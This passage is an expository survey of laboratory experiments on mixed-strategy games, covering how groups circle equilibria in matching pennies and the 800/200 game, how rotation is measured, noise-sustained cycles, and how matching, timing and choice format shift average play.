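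Such a population still has an equilibrium if there are not too many computers, because the people can offset them. Suppose that a quarter of the column players in the 800/200 game are programs that choose Left half the time. The share of Left in the whole column group must be 0.2 to keep row players indifferent. The remaining three quarters must therefore choose Left with probability z, where

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75z = 0.2

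which gives z = 0.1. People in the column role should halve their usual frequency of Left.

The participants who were not naive moved in the right direction, but not far enough to restore the equilibrium. They still reacted better than the naive players and stayed closer to equilibrium play. A short quantitative test helped predict who would be naive, and people who played well in the first session tended to play well in the second. These results suggest that a single learning rule with the same parameters for everyone will misdescribe both the naive players, who hardly respond to the payoffs, and the others, who respond too little.

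How people mix their choices also depends on how hard the game looks. Alcocer Argüello added options to matching pennies that were never better than the existing ones. In theory this should make no important difference, but some players moved closer to choosing as if by coin toss. In another version with higher payoffs, players came relatively close to the equilibrium. A person's apparent learning rule may therefore partly reflect how much attention they give the game.

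In another treatment, Alcocer Argüello added computer players that gave people no strategic reason to change their choices. Any money the computers won went to no one, so people had no need to care how much their opponents earned. Play moved closer to the equilibrium, which suggests that some people had been choosing partly to raise the total earned by both players.

That motive could account for some of the errors in asymmetric games. In the 800/200 game, the two players together earn 800 at Top and Left and 200 everywhere else. If row players choose Top 60 percent of the time, a column player earns 80 on average from Left and 120 from Right. Choosing Left costs the column player 40 points and raises the row player's average by 400. Column players who choose Left too often may be slow to learn, or they may be willing to give up a few points so that the row player earns many more. It is hard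 to tell these explanations apart using only choices made against human opponents.

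## Do groups circle the equilibrium in the laboratory?

Laboratory groups circle the equilibrium in the direction the payoffs imply. The turning is slow, though, and people's choices vary so much from round to round that nobody could see it by watching a session. In Selten and Chmura's twelve games, an average group needed between 17 and 150 rounds for each net turn. The shape of the path is harder to establish, because a group on a closed loop and a group on an inward spiral that chance keeps disturbing can produce very similar measurements.

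### How chance hides a cycle

If four people on each side toss fair coins to choose heads or tails, the number of heads in a group has a variance of 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.25. Because each round is a fresh draw, the state typically jumps about 0.5 from one round to the next, half the width of the square. In Xu and Wang's matching pennies experiment, the systematic movement at a typical distance from the center was only about 0.1 a round.

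How often a group visits each position may not reveal a cycle either. Xu and Wang counted how often their 12 groups visited each of the 25 possible states. Over 3,576 rounds, the groups were at the center 485 times, compared with about 503 expected from coin tossing. They were on an edge of the square 872 times, compared with 838 expected. By these counts, the two shares had standard deviations of 0.252 and 0.253. The counts look like those from coin tossing, so the evidence for a cycle has to come from the order of the states.

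Chance also produces turns around the equilibrium. Each jump moves the state through an angle of up to half a turn in either direction. If people choose at random, all these angles are about equally likely, and the variance of one angle, measured in turns, is 1/12. Over 200 rounds, the net number of turns then has a standard deviation of √(200/12), or about 4. The Bonn groups differed by about this much. In the sixth of the twelve games, for example, the standard deviation across groups was about 4.5 turns.

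A cycle of 0.05 turns a round adds 10 turns over 200 rounds, which is noticeable even in a single group. A cycle of 0.015 turns a round adds only 3, so detecting it takes many groups. *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (2013) reports a similar limit for that game, where tests on twelve groups could confirm the cycles only in records longer than 150 rounds.

### Measures that depend on the order of states

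Researchers use several measures of rotation, all of which change sign if the record of a session is read backward. Random choices look the same in both directions, so they give each measure an average of zero.

The net-crossings method counts the state's jumps across a line drawn from the equilibrium straight down to the edge of the square. A jump from right to left, which is clockwise, counts as −1, and a jump from left to right counts as +1. A jump that starts or ends on the line counts as half. The total is the net number of turns, and dividing it by the number of rounds gives the frequency. *Evolutionary Rotation in Switching Incentive Zero-Sum Games* (Wang and Xu, 2012) describes a related index from *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*. This index divides the difference between the crossings in the two directions by the total number of crossings, so it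 measures how consistently a group turns but not how fast.

Xu and Wang define the velocity in a round as half the difference between the next state and the previous one. The mean velocity at a state is the average over all rounds in which a group was there. Their groups were at (0, 1), the top left corner, nine times. The average state just before was (0.28, 0.47) and the average state just after was (0.56, 0.78), so the mean velocity there was (0.139, 0.153), which points up and to the right, clockwise around the center.

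The previous state matters because extreme states usually arise by chance. If players choose by tossing coins, a group that happens to reach a corner will usually be nearer the center one round later, which looks like a strong inward force. The group was usually nearer the center one round earlier too, so including the previous state when measuring movement cancels this apparent force.

If people choose independently every round, a group jumps from state A to state B as often as from B to A, even if it visits A far more often than B. Physicists call this detailed balance. A cycle breaks it, because a group that turns clockwise makes more jumps in one direction than in the other. The two directions can differ even when the group visits each state at a steady rate. In *Bertrand-Edgeworth-Shapley Cycle in a 2 × 2 Game*, Xu and Wang (2010) recorded 3,588 jumps by 12 groups among 25 states, or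 only about a dozen for each of the 300 pairs of states. A single pair therefore shows very little, but they found that the imbalances together formed a ring.

### The symmetric game

In Xu and Wang's 12 sessions, 96 undergraduates at Zhejiang University played against randomly drawn opponents. After every round, they saw both players' choices and their own payoff. They earned 57.50 yuan on average for about two hours.

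The mean state was (0.510, 0.490), almost exactly the equilibrium. The velocities formed a clockwise pattern over the whole square. Across the 24 states other than the center, the angle between the velocity and the displacement from the mean state averaged 89 degrees, with a standard deviation of 8. Random directions would give nearly the same average, 90 degrees, but a standard deviation of 52, so the evidence for circling comes from the small spread.

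Xu and Wang found that speed rose with distance from the center, with an estimated regression slope of 0.276, so a state 0.5 from the center moved sideways by about 0.14 a round on average. Chance explains a small part of this increase, because groups rarely visited the corners and average movements based on few observations tend to be longer. By a rough calculation, random play alone would give a slope of about 0.04. The standard error of 0.001 for the estimated slope is too small, because its calculation treats every round as a separate observation when there were only 12 independent groups.

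If the state moved smoothly around a circle, the slope would mean that it turned by 16 degrees a round, since sin 16° = 0.276, and completed a circle in about 22 rounds. With noise, the slope can mean something quite different. Suppose that, on average, the next displacement from the center is the present one turned clockwise by an angle θ and shrunk to a fraction ρ of its length, with random scatter of equal size in both groups. Then the previous displacement was, on average, the present one turned counterclockwise by θ and also shrunk to ρ of its length. Half the difference between the next and previous displacements is therefore, on average, entirely sideways, and its length is ρ sin θ times that of the present displacement.

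A slope of 0.276 therefore fits a turn of θ = 16° per round with no shrinking, which gives a cycle of about 22 rounds. It also fits a quarter turn per round with ρ = 0.276, which gives a four-round cycle that loses almost three quarters of its size each round. The velocity is at right angles to the displacement in both cases, so the right angle is not evidence that the cycle keeps its size.

The nine visits to (0, 1) suggest strong damping, though nine observations are few. One round later, the average state had kept only about a fifth of its outward displacement and had moved sideways by about a third of the original distance. On a perfect 22-round cycle, it would have kept 96 percent of its outward displacement.

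Replicator dynamics also fits the velocities near the corners poorly. It implies no movement at a corner, but the observed velocities were largest there. This pattern resembles Friedman's linear rule or a noisy best reply to what players have just seen. However, a small group can reach a corner by accident while its members are still willing to choose the other option, so this comparison is more appropriate for large populations than for groups of four.

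### Reversing the payoffs reverses the rotation

The symmetric game has one payoff table, so its rotation has only one predicted direction. A better test changes the payoffs while the same people keep playing, as Binmore and colleagues did in their minimax experiment at the University of Michigan in the late 1990s. Thirteen groups, with six people in each role, played the experiment's seven games over 825 rounds. Wang and Xu, the same two researchers under reversed names, reanalyzed the data. They simplified each game to a two-by-two companion, which let them plot every group in the square.

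When the state moves from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂), the round contributes x₁y₂ − y₁x₂ to their measure. For example, a move from (5/6, 1/6) to (4/6, 3/6) contributes 15/36 − 4/36 = 11/36. Positive numbers mean counterclockwise movement, and each completed loop adds twice the area it encloses.

Four of the five games played for money had mixed equilibria, and their payoffs implied counterclockwise rotation in two and clockwise rotation in two. Wang and Xu found the predicted direction in all 13 groups in each of the four games. The rotation totals averaged 1.07 in both counterclockwise games and −1.96 and −2.28 in the clockwise ones. In a group of six, one loop at the typical distance from equilibrium expected by chance adds roughly 0.46, so −1.96 corresponds to about four net clockwise turns over that game's 150 rounds.

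The remaining game played for money had an equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice. Its average of 0.07 was indistinguishable from zero, as expected in a game with no mixed equilibrium to circle. In a practice game with a mixed equilibrium, 11 of the 13 groups circled in the predicted direction. A flaw in the measure or a habit such as favoring the left-hand button would not easily explain these results, because the direction followed the payoffs.

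Some groups also rotated consistently more than others. Total rotation ranged from 0.62 to 1.56 times that of the average group, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all groups respond equally. Hopkins's model of aggregate learning implies that differences between people in how strongly they react to payoffs would produce this pattern.

### How fast the Bonn groups turned

Xu and Wang (2010), in *Social Spiral Pattern in Experimental 2x2 Games*, had already reported spiral patterns in Selten and Chmura's data. With Shuang Wang, they later counted the turns in all twelve games for *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games*. The average count was clockwise in every game, ranging from 1.3 to 12 turns in 200 rounds. It differed significantly from zero in eleven games, and it did not differ significantly between the first and second hundred rounds.

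The table shows the frequencies in turns per unit of time for the theories and turns per round for the groups. Each row covers one pair of games with the same equilibrium.

| Equilibrium (Top, Left) | Replicator, both games | Adjusted, constant sum | Adjusted, with bonus | Observed, constant sum | Observed, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.91 | 0.145 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
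| 0.18, 0.73 | 0.301 | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| 0.27, 0.91 | 0.224 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.36, 0.82 | 0.325 | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 0.36, 0.73 | 0.375 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| 0.45, 0.64 | 0.419 | 0.107 | 0.088 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

The equilibria in the table follow from the payoffs. The article's own table lists the two coordinates in the opposite order from its formula, and it places the counting line for the first game at (0.91, 0.09). If the first coordinate were the share of Top, groups would almost never have crossed that line, because all four players would have had to choose Top at once and players chose it only 8 percent of the time. Yet the groups averaged more than three net turns. The count probably used the right point with the axes exchanged, which would also reverse the apparent direction of rotation. The direction in these games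 is therefore less certain than the article suggests, although the reversals in the Michigan data support the prediction.

The sixth game shows how the predictions arise.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | 7, 1 | 1, 7 |
| Row: Bottom | 3, 5 | 8, 0 |

Let x be the share of Top and y the share of Left. Top pays Row 11y − 7 more than Bottom, and Left pays Column 5 − 11x more than Right, so the equilibrium is x = 5/11 and y = 7/11. Near it, replicator dynamics for the deviations u and v is

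u′ = 11x(1 − x)v = 2.73v

v′ = −11y(1 − y)u = −2.55u

Under standard replicator dynamics, the state circles the equilibrium at √(2.73 × 2.55) = 2.63 radians, or 0.419 turns, per unit of time. Adjusted replicator dynamics divides each equation by the group's average payoff, which is 4.82 for Row and 3.18 for Column. This lowers the rate to 2.63/√(4.82 × 3.18) = 0.67 radians, or 0.107 turns. The laboratory groups made 0.051 turns a round, or about one turn every 20 rounds.

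### What the speeds can test

If one unit of theoretical time were one round, replicator dynamics and its adjusted version would both be far too fast in the sixth game. A regression of the observed frequencies on the predicted ones gave a slope of 0.157 for replicator dynamics and 0.519 for the adjusted version. The three researchers were puzzled that neither slope was close to 1. The gap is weak evidence against the theories, because their unit of time need not equal a round. If it lasted about two rounds, adjusted replicator dynamics would predict the right speed.

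The theories predict that the frequencies in different games should be proportional, so a regression line should pass through zero. The intercept is 0.001 for adjusted replicator dynamics and −0.018 for replicator dynamics, and the latter is close to being significantly different from zero. The observed speeds also varied about ninefold between the slowest and fastest games, which is closer to the sevenfold range under adjusted replicator dynamics than to the threefold range under replicator dynamics.

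The paired games allow a more direct comparison of the two rules. Adjusted replicator dynamics predicts turning 4 to 18 percent slower in every game with the bonus. With the bonus, turning was slower in three pairs and faster in the other three. With six or twelve groups per game, the averages are too imprecise to detect differences of this size, so the pairs favor neither rule.

A more serious difficulty is that the equilibrium's distance from the center of the square predicts the cycle frequencies as well as replicator dynamics does. Each explains about 78 percent of the variation between the games, and adjusted replicator dynamics explains 80 percent. *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* reports this result as unexplained and warns that the match with theory could be a coincidence.

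The payoffs explain why the two predictors are so similar. In each of the twelve games, a player's payoff advantage changes by exactly 11 points as the other group goes from unanimous play of one option to unanimous play of the other. The frequency under replicator dynamics is therefore

(11/2π) √[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)]

where x and y are the equilibrium shares. Across these games, it depends only on where the equilibrium lies, and it falls as the equilibrium approaches an edge. Position could also affect speed without any help from replicator dynamics. In the first game, players chose Top so rarely that, if they chose independently, all four row players would choose Bottom in about 72 percent of rounds. A group cannot complete a turn until somebody chooses Top.

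The same problem affects the ranking of rotation strengths in the Michigan games. Wang and Xu rescaled the payoffs before calculating the predicted speeds, which then reduce to √[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)]. Apart from a factor for group size, the same expression gives how widely a group scatters by chance, and their measure of rotation grows with that scatter. They report that the predicted and observed rankings agree exactly, but two of the four observed averages are equal to two decimal places.

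An experimenter could separate the effect of payoffs from that of the equilibrium's position by comparing games that have the same equilibrium but different stakes. McKelvey and colleagues' game C, for example, is their game A with every prize multiplied by four. Replicator dynamics predicts four times as many turns around the equilibrium in C. Adjusted replicator dynamics predicts no change, because the average payoffs also quadruple.

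### A damped cycle that noise keeps going

Both versions of replicator dynamics imply that a cycle near the equilibrium keeps exactly or nearly the same size. *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* tests this by comparing the average radius in the first hundred rounds with that in the second hundred, and no game showed a significant change. But the radius is a poor measure of size because it sums the distances of the crossings, counting those in one direction as positive and those in the other as negative, so it also depends on how consistently the group turned. Its values were mostly around 0.02, far less than the change in a strategy's share when one person switches.

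A steady radius would also fit rules under which the cycle would die out without noise. A pendulum with friction swings in smaller and smaller arcs until it stops, but if people keep bumping into it at random, it never stops. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) explains that random noise contains every frequency, and that a damped system responds most strongly to frequencies near its own. Russell and Blythe (2013), in *Macroscopically-observable probability currents in finite populations*, describe how Alan McKane and Timothy Newman found this effect in models of predators and prey, where cycles that died out in very large populations persisted in finite ones.

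Near the equilibrium, noisy best replies follow the damped spiral found earlier for the logit rule, which in general form is

u′ = −du + kv

v′ = −dv − ku

where d is the pull toward the resting point and k is the speed of turning. Now add random shocks of equal strength D to both groups. Zia, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Manifest and Subtle Cyclic Behavior in Nonequilibrium Steady States*, give formulas for the long-run behavior of such systems. Applied here, the variance of each share settles at D/d, and the state turns at an average of k radians per unit of time, whatever its distance from the resting point.

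A stronger pull d keeps the state closer to the resting point but does not change the average turning speed. An experimenter who counts net turns therefore measures k, but cannot tell from the count whether the cycle would die out if the noise stopped.

*Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (Sanders, Galla and Shapiro, 2011) simulates two computer players of matching pennies who adjust their probabilities of heads in small steps toward whatever pays more. Each player is also pulled back toward a slowly moving average of its own past probabilities. When each player knows the other's probabilities, both settle at one half. When they see only each other's choices and have to estimate the probabilities, they keep circling the equilibrium in irregular loops called quasicycles. The study concerns a machine-learning method rather than human behavior, but people in a laboratory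 also see choices, not probabilities. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) finds similar cycles when learners sample only a limited number of their opponents' moves before adjusting.

In a neutrally stable cycle, by contrast, nothing pulls the state back to its old loop after a shock, so each shock moves it to a new loop and the shocks add up. Russell and Blythe note that in predator-prey models with neutral cycles, this drift eventually drives a species to extinction. The equivalent in matching pennies would be a group that drifts to the edges and abandons one of its choices. Xu and Wang's groups did not do this over 300 rounds, and they visited the edges about as often as groups choosing by coin toss would. Some of the scatter in their choices may not have affected their later behavior, in which case neutral cycles would widen more slowly. Even so, a damped cycle with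 noise explains the results better than neutral cycles do. An outward spiral fits worst, because it would leave groups near the edges most of the time.

Noise can also cause rotation under a rule that has no tendency to rotate. Russell and Blythe simulated two competing species whose numbers, without noise, go straight to a resting point. When the noise was stronger for one species, the state rotated around the resting point at 0.97 radians per unit of time, close to the 0.98 they calculated. The direction depended on which species had more noise. Unequal noise probably does not explain the laboratory results, because the direction of rotation in the Michigan games reversed when the payoffs did.

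Researchers should be careful with angles because the state in the same simulations often passed very close to the resting point or jumped over it, and the angle of a turn means little in those cases. Xu and Wang's groups were exactly at the center in 14 percent of rounds. Net crossings have the same weakness, since a jump straight through the equilibrium is neither clockwise nor counterclockwise.

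### Later measurements

Zhao's experiment on the 800/200 game and a second asymmetric game looked for cycles in another way, by comparing successive states and classifying each change by whether each of the two shares rose or fell. For example, in the rectangle where row players gain from Top and column players gain from Right, a change is clockwise if the share of Top rises and the share of Left falls. A change toward the equilibrium in both shares is diagonal, and a change away from it in both is counterdiagonal. This method requires no line and no estimate of an angle, but it doesn't measure how far the state moves.

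One sample pair in the 800/200 game, choosing once every six seconds, always played the best replies to the previous round. They moved clockwise through the four corners, completing a cycle every four rounds, several times as fast as the quickest Bonn groups. Other pairs and groups usually moved clockwise too, but sometimes drifted close to the equilibrium and sometimes away from it.

Zhao also estimated a rule in which a player's regret determines the size of the next adjustment. Regret is the amount by which the player's payoff fell short of the best available one, divided by the largest payoff in the game. In the 800/200 game, a row player who mixes evenly against an evenly split column group earns 250 instead of the possible 400, a regret of 150/800, or about 0.19. The rule is

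change in mix = β × regret × (direction of the better choice) + noise

and it produces clockwise movement whenever β is positive. In the journal version of the study, Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, compare play across the different ways of matching players, timing their choices and letting them mix. According to Zhao, regret-based dynamics of this kind captured regularities in all of them.

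Zhao points out that clockwise movement cannot show whether a cycle is shrinking, constant or growing. Wang, Chen and Wang (2016), in *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, found the same limit when they tested 15 models of rock-paper-scissors. The models usually agreed on the direction of rotation but differed in how fast the state should move at different places. Comparing speeds across the states distinguished the models, and replicator dynamics was among the worst of the six without free parameters. Xu and Wang's velocities for matching pennies would allow a similar comparison, though their groups of four reached only 25 states and visited some of them fewer than 20 times.

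## How do matching, timing and choice format change the result?

Average play comes closest to the mixed equilibrium when each person plays against the whole opposing group at once. When people face one opponent at a time, average play is closer to an even split, whatever the prizes. The pace of play, the way people enter their choices and the names of the roles can also shift the results. Most of the experiments described so far held these conditions fixed, so their findings could partly reflect those conditions.

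### Group matching, displayed history and group size

Friedman varied the conditions in the 26 sessions reported in 1996. Bouchez and Friedman summarize more than 300 runs from those sessions and some later ones. Each run lasted 10 to 16 periods, with the same game and conditions throughout. Some runs used random pairwise matching and others mean matching. In some, the screen showed how the other group's choices had divided in every earlier period, while in others players saw only their own past choices and payoffs.

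A player's equilibrium mix depends entirely on the opponent's payoffs, which players never saw, so nobody could have calculated it. If a group approached the equilibrium, it did so by adjusting its choices.

One of the games had two groups and matches Friedman's market of buyers and sellers. Its payoffs, labeled as in that market, are as follows, with the buyer's first.

| | Seller: Honest | Seller: Cheat |
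|---|---|---|
| Buyer: Inspect | 2, 2 | 0, −1 |
| Buyer: Trust | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |

If a share q of sellers is honest, a buyer earns 2q by inspecting and 4q − 1 by trusting, which are equal at q = 0.5. If a share p of buyers inspects, a seller earns 3 − p by being honest and 4 − 5p by cheating, which are equal at p = 0.25. The equilibrium is therefore (p, q) = (0.25, 0.50), and the payoffs push the state counterclockwise around it.

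The first session with this game had four runs of ten periods each, all without a displayed history.

| Run | Matching | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | Counterclockwise spiral away from the equilibrium |
| 2 | Mean | Two tidy counterclockwise loops, neither closing in nor widening |
| 3 | Random pairwise | At best a weak drift toward the equilibrium |
| 4 | Mean | Counterclockwise spiral, possibly closing in |

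Runs 1 and 4 had identical payoffs and matching, yet one path widened and the other narrowed. The players' extra practice by run 4 could explain the difference, but so could chance, since ten periods allow only a turn or two. Play rotated in the same direction in these runs under mean matching, but they provide almost no evidence about whether cycles grow or shrink.

Bouchez and Friedman also measured how often play settled down. They called play tightly settled if the number of people choosing a strategy differed from its median by less than one person on average, and loosely settled if by less than two. In the second halves of runs, play was tightly settled in over 70 percent of cases and loosely settled in over 98 percent. Most of the cases that met only the loose standard came from two-group games with a single equilibrium, the family that includes matching pennies.

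The loose standard is easy to meet. If 16 people each toss a fair coin every period, the number of heads differs from eight by about 1.6 on average, so even a group that large would usually count as loosely settled. Six coin tossers would often meet the tight standard. The high rates therefore rule out large swings, but they don't rule out random choice in small groups. About 79 percent of the loosely settled cases were also within two players of a Nash equilibrium. This is better evidence for the theory, though the tolerance is just as wide.

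Play settled faster under mean matching than under random pairwise matching, and faster with a displayed history than without one. Mean matching is faster partly because it gives players more information. Suppose 60 percent of sellers are honest, so trusting earns 1.4 on average and inspecting earns 1.2. Under mean matching, a buyer who trusts and knows the payoff table can work out the share of honest sellers from the payoff of 1.4. Under random pairwise matching, the same buyer would need roughly a hundred rounds to detect the 0.2 advantage, because trusting earns either 3 or −1 in each round.

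Group size can also affect how often players cooperate. In some sessions, the experimenters split the players into groups of two or four for a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. Some players cooperated, especially in the smaller groups. Cooperation was noticeably less common in sessions where groups always had more than six members.

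Players face a similar temptation in the buyer-seller game, where buyers and sellers each earn 3 if buyers trust and sellers are honest, compared with 1 and 2.75 in equilibrium. A small group might therefore keep trying for that outcome, which would look like a failure to reach equilibrium.

### One payoff table, two results

Oprea and colleagues tested whether the number of groups alone can change where play ends up. They used Hawk-Dove, which can be played within one group or between two. If a share s of a player's opponents choose Hawk, Hawk earns 15 − 15s and Dove earns 9 − 6s, so the two earn the same at s = 2/3.

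In a single group, this balance corrects itself. When more than two thirds choose Hawk, Hawk pays less than Dove and its share falls. With two groups, each group's payoffs depend only on what the other group does. Suppose 70 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second choose Hawk. Members of the first group earn 6 from Hawk and 5.4 from Dove, so more of them choose Hawk. Members of the second earn 4.5 from Hawk and 4.8 from Dove, so more of them choose Dove. The difference grows until the first group is all Hawks and the second all Doves.

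The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 people and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods, during which people could switch choices at any moment. In half of the periods everyone was in one group, and in the other half the computer split them into two groups. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but nobody knew which was in use, so people could not deliberately coordinate on the change.

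The share of Hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there when the players formed one group, but with two groups, the groups' shares differed by about 60 percentage points by the end of a period. The same comparison with a single group gave a difference of 23 points, about what chance would produce. The split between the two groups was incomplete because one or two people in each usually chose differently from the rest.

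In the one-group periods, groups stayed near equilibrium even though players reacted only weakly to payoffs. About 60 percent were choosing the better-paying option at any moment, because the two options paid almost the same. In the two-group periods, the payoff gap widened and the figure rose to about 80 percent. According to the experiment's *Online Appendices* (2023), most players eventually specialized in one option, more often Hawk, so individuals did not mix in the equilibrium proportions.

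Friedman's earlier sessions of the two-group game, with runs of only 10 to 16 rounds, gave different results. Oprea and colleagues report that play came within one player of the predicted one-sided equilibrium in only 14 percent of cases and stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 percent. The later design allowed far more adjustment, but it also changed the payoffs and screens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time.

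Matching pennies also has two groups and lacks the self-correction found in a single group. Its payoffs make the groups' choices cycle instead of driving the groups apart, because one group gains by matching and the other by avoiding a match.

### Eight ways to play the same games

Friedman and Zhao varied three conditions at once. Players faced either one opponent for a period or the average of the other group. They chose either every six seconds or whenever they liked, with the computer recording the state twice a second. They either picked one option or set a mixture with a slider. A player who set the slider at 30 percent received the average payoff of that mixture, not the result of a random draw.

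Each of the eight combinations of these conditions had one session. Everyone played the 800/200 game, a second asymmetric game and a control.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | 300, 100 | 100, 300 |
| Row: Bottom | 100, 200 | 700, 100 |

In the game's mixed equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability one third and Column plays Left with probability three quarters. The maximin mixtures, which maximize each player's guaranteed expected payoff, are three quarters Top and two thirds Left. In the control game, Bottom always pays Row more than Top, and Left is Column's best reply to Bottom, so the only equilibrium is Bottom and Left.

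Zhao averaged the state over each period, leaving out the first period of each block and the first 18 seconds of the others, and measured the straight-line distance in the square from that average to each prediction. Both mixed equilibria lie 0.30 from the even split at the center.

| Game | Matching | Average Top, Left | Distance to equilibrium | Distance to even split | Distance to maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
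| 800/200 | Mean | 0.605, 0.289 | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.463 |
| 800/200 | Pairs | 0.501, 0.440 | 0.247 | 0.115 | 0.321 |
| Second game | Mean | 0.371, 0.632 | 0.157 | 0.224 | 0.398 |
| Second game | Pairs | 0.523, 0.519 | 0.313 | 0.124 | 0.295 |
| Control | Mean | 0.083, 0.804 | 0.219 | 0.521 | 0.219 |
| Control | Pairs | 0.106, 0.752 | 0.283 | 0.479 | 0.283 |

Under mean matching, the mixed equilibrium was the best of these predictions in both asymmetric games. When players were matched in pairs, an even split predicted choices better than the equilibrium did. Row players in the paired 800/200 game chose Top almost exactly half the time, but both the equilibrium and an even split predict that. Column players chose Left 44 percent of the time, while the equilibrium predicts 20 percent.

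In the control game, the equilibrium requires no mixing and Row needs only to avoid an option that always pays less, yet average play was 0.22 to 0.28 away from equilibrium. A distance of 0.15 in a game with a mixed equilibrium is therefore fairly small for this experiment.

Maximin predicted choices poorly. Zhao concludes that the mixed equilibrium predicted them better in every condition, which is slightly too strong, since the pairs in the second game were marginally closer to maximin by average distance. Those pairs were much closer to the even split than to either prediction. People in these games apparently did not try to protect themselves by playing the safe mixture.

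Zhao also rejects quantal response equilibrium, because the best-fitting version always lay at or very near one end of its range, either the mixed equilibrium or the even split. The published averages suggest an exception in the 800/200 game under mean matching. Average play there was about 0.14 from the mixed equilibrium but only about 0.07 from the quantal response equilibrium with β = 2.5, which is (0.63, 0.22). Noisy best replies therefore describe the row group's excess of Top better than the mixed equilibrium does. In the second game they predict too little Top, so Zhao's objection holds there.

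Averages over matching hide the effects of timing and choice format. The next table gives the approximate distances in each of the eight settings, calculated from Zhao's regression estimates and averaged over the two asymmetric games.

| Choice | Timing | Matching | Distance to equilibrium | Distance to even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Every six seconds | Mean | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Slider | Continuous | Mean | 0.11 | 0.24 |
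| One option | Every six seconds | Mean | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| One option | Continuous | Mean | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| One option | Every six seconds | Pairs | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Slider | Every six seconds | Pairs | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| One option | Continuous | Pairs | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Slider | Continuous | Pairs | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The equilibrium predicted play better than an even split in all four settings with mean matching, but worse in all four with pairs. Sliders brought play closer to equilibrium under mean matching, but in pairs they moved it toward the center, perhaps because many people left the slider near the middle. Continuous time moved pairs farther from equilibrium and made little difference to groups with sliders.

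Each row comes from a single session, so one unusual set of participants could account for its result. The effect of matching is more secure than the others because it appears in both games and the comparison uses four sessions of each type. However, periods lasted 90 seconds for pairs and 150 seconds for groups, so groups also had more time to adjust.

### Why pairs average near an even split

Suppose two people playing the 800/200 game each choose the best reply to the other's previous choice. They go through the following rounds and then start again.

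| Round | Row, Column | Row earns | Column earns | Who switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top, Left | 800 | 0 | Column |
| 2 | Top, Right | 0 | 200 | Row |
| 3 | Bottom, Right | 200 | 0 | Column |
| 4 | Bottom, Left | 0 | 200 | Row |

Each corner comes up once in four rounds, so Top and Left each occur half the time. The sizes of the prizes do not affect this average, because a best reply depends only on which option pays more. Raising the large prize from 201 to 8,000 would lower the equilibrium share of Left from about one half to almost zero, but the pair would behave in the same way and still play Left half the time.

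In the cycle, Row averages 250 a round, compared with 160 in equilibrium, while Column averages 100, the same as in equilibrium. *On the Empirical Relevance of Correlated Equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) also reports average play that earned more than the only Nash equilibrium, in a different game that resembled matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors. That play was close to a correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of choices in which no player would gain by deviating if an outside signal told each player what to choose. The cycle through the corners in the 800/200 game is not a correlated equilibrium, because a row player told to play Bottom would earn more on average by playing Top.

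Under mean matching, a group whose members differ in their beliefs or response speeds can avoid the corners. Only some members switch at a time, so the state stays inside the square. The group can then settle near an uneven split or circle it, which a pair cannot do when each player must choose a single option.

In continuous time the average also depends on how long a pair stays at each corner. At Top and Right the row player forgoes 200 out of a possible 800, a regret of 0.25 by Zhao's measure. At each of the other three corners, the player who should switch has a regret of 1. If people waited in inverse proportion to their regret, the pair would spend four sevenths of its time at Top and Right, and would play Top 0.71 of the time and Left 0.29. This would look like an own-payoff effect even though neither player was mixing. The pairs with definite choices in continuous time were much closer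 to the even split, so they must have reacted to small regrets nearly as fast as to large ones.

### How people moved

Zhao's direction counts, described in the previous section, also vary with the setting. The table gives approximate shares of all changes from one observation to the next for pairs, again averaged over the two asymmetric games. "Both switch inward" means that both players moved toward their equilibrium shares. The remaining changes, in which both moved outward, were rare.

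| Choice | Timing | Clockwise | Counterclockwise | Both switch inward | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Every six seconds | 49% | 17% | 25% | 5% |
| One option | Every six seconds | 44% | 11% | 21% | 26% |
| Slider | Continuous | 36% | 17% | 6% | 40% |
| One option | Continuous | 33% | 4% | 4% | 61% |

Two people tossing coins every six seconds would produce each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. Clockwise moves, as expected from the payoffs, were the most common in every setting. The pairs with definite choices moved clockwise four times as often as counterclockwise, though far less regularly than a pair that always played best replies would.

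Zhao suggests that when both players switch at once, it may be a sign of anticipation. A column player at Top and Right who foresees that Row will go to Bottom can switch to Left at the same moment and keep winning. But when players made a definite choice every six seconds, both switched in only 21 percent of moves, less than the 25 percent expected if they had tossed coins, so these moves are weak evidence that people looked ahead. Such moves almost disappeared in continuous time, since two people rarely switch within the same half second.

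Many rules could produce clockwise play. Zhao fitted a regret rule, in which β measures how strongly players respond to regret. For row players in pairs who used sliders every six seconds, β was about 1.14 in the second game and 0.92 in the 800/200 game. When both players in the 800/200 game mix evenly, Row's regret is about 0.19, so Row's probability of Top should rise by about 0.17 in the next round. Column players in the same setting had a β of only 0.44, which may help explain why they kept choosing Left too often.

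β was positive in every setting, and in continuous time it was much larger for definite choices than for sliders. This is to be expected, since a person who picks one option can only move all the way. Mean matching made row players respond more strongly in continuous time but had no clear effect on column players.

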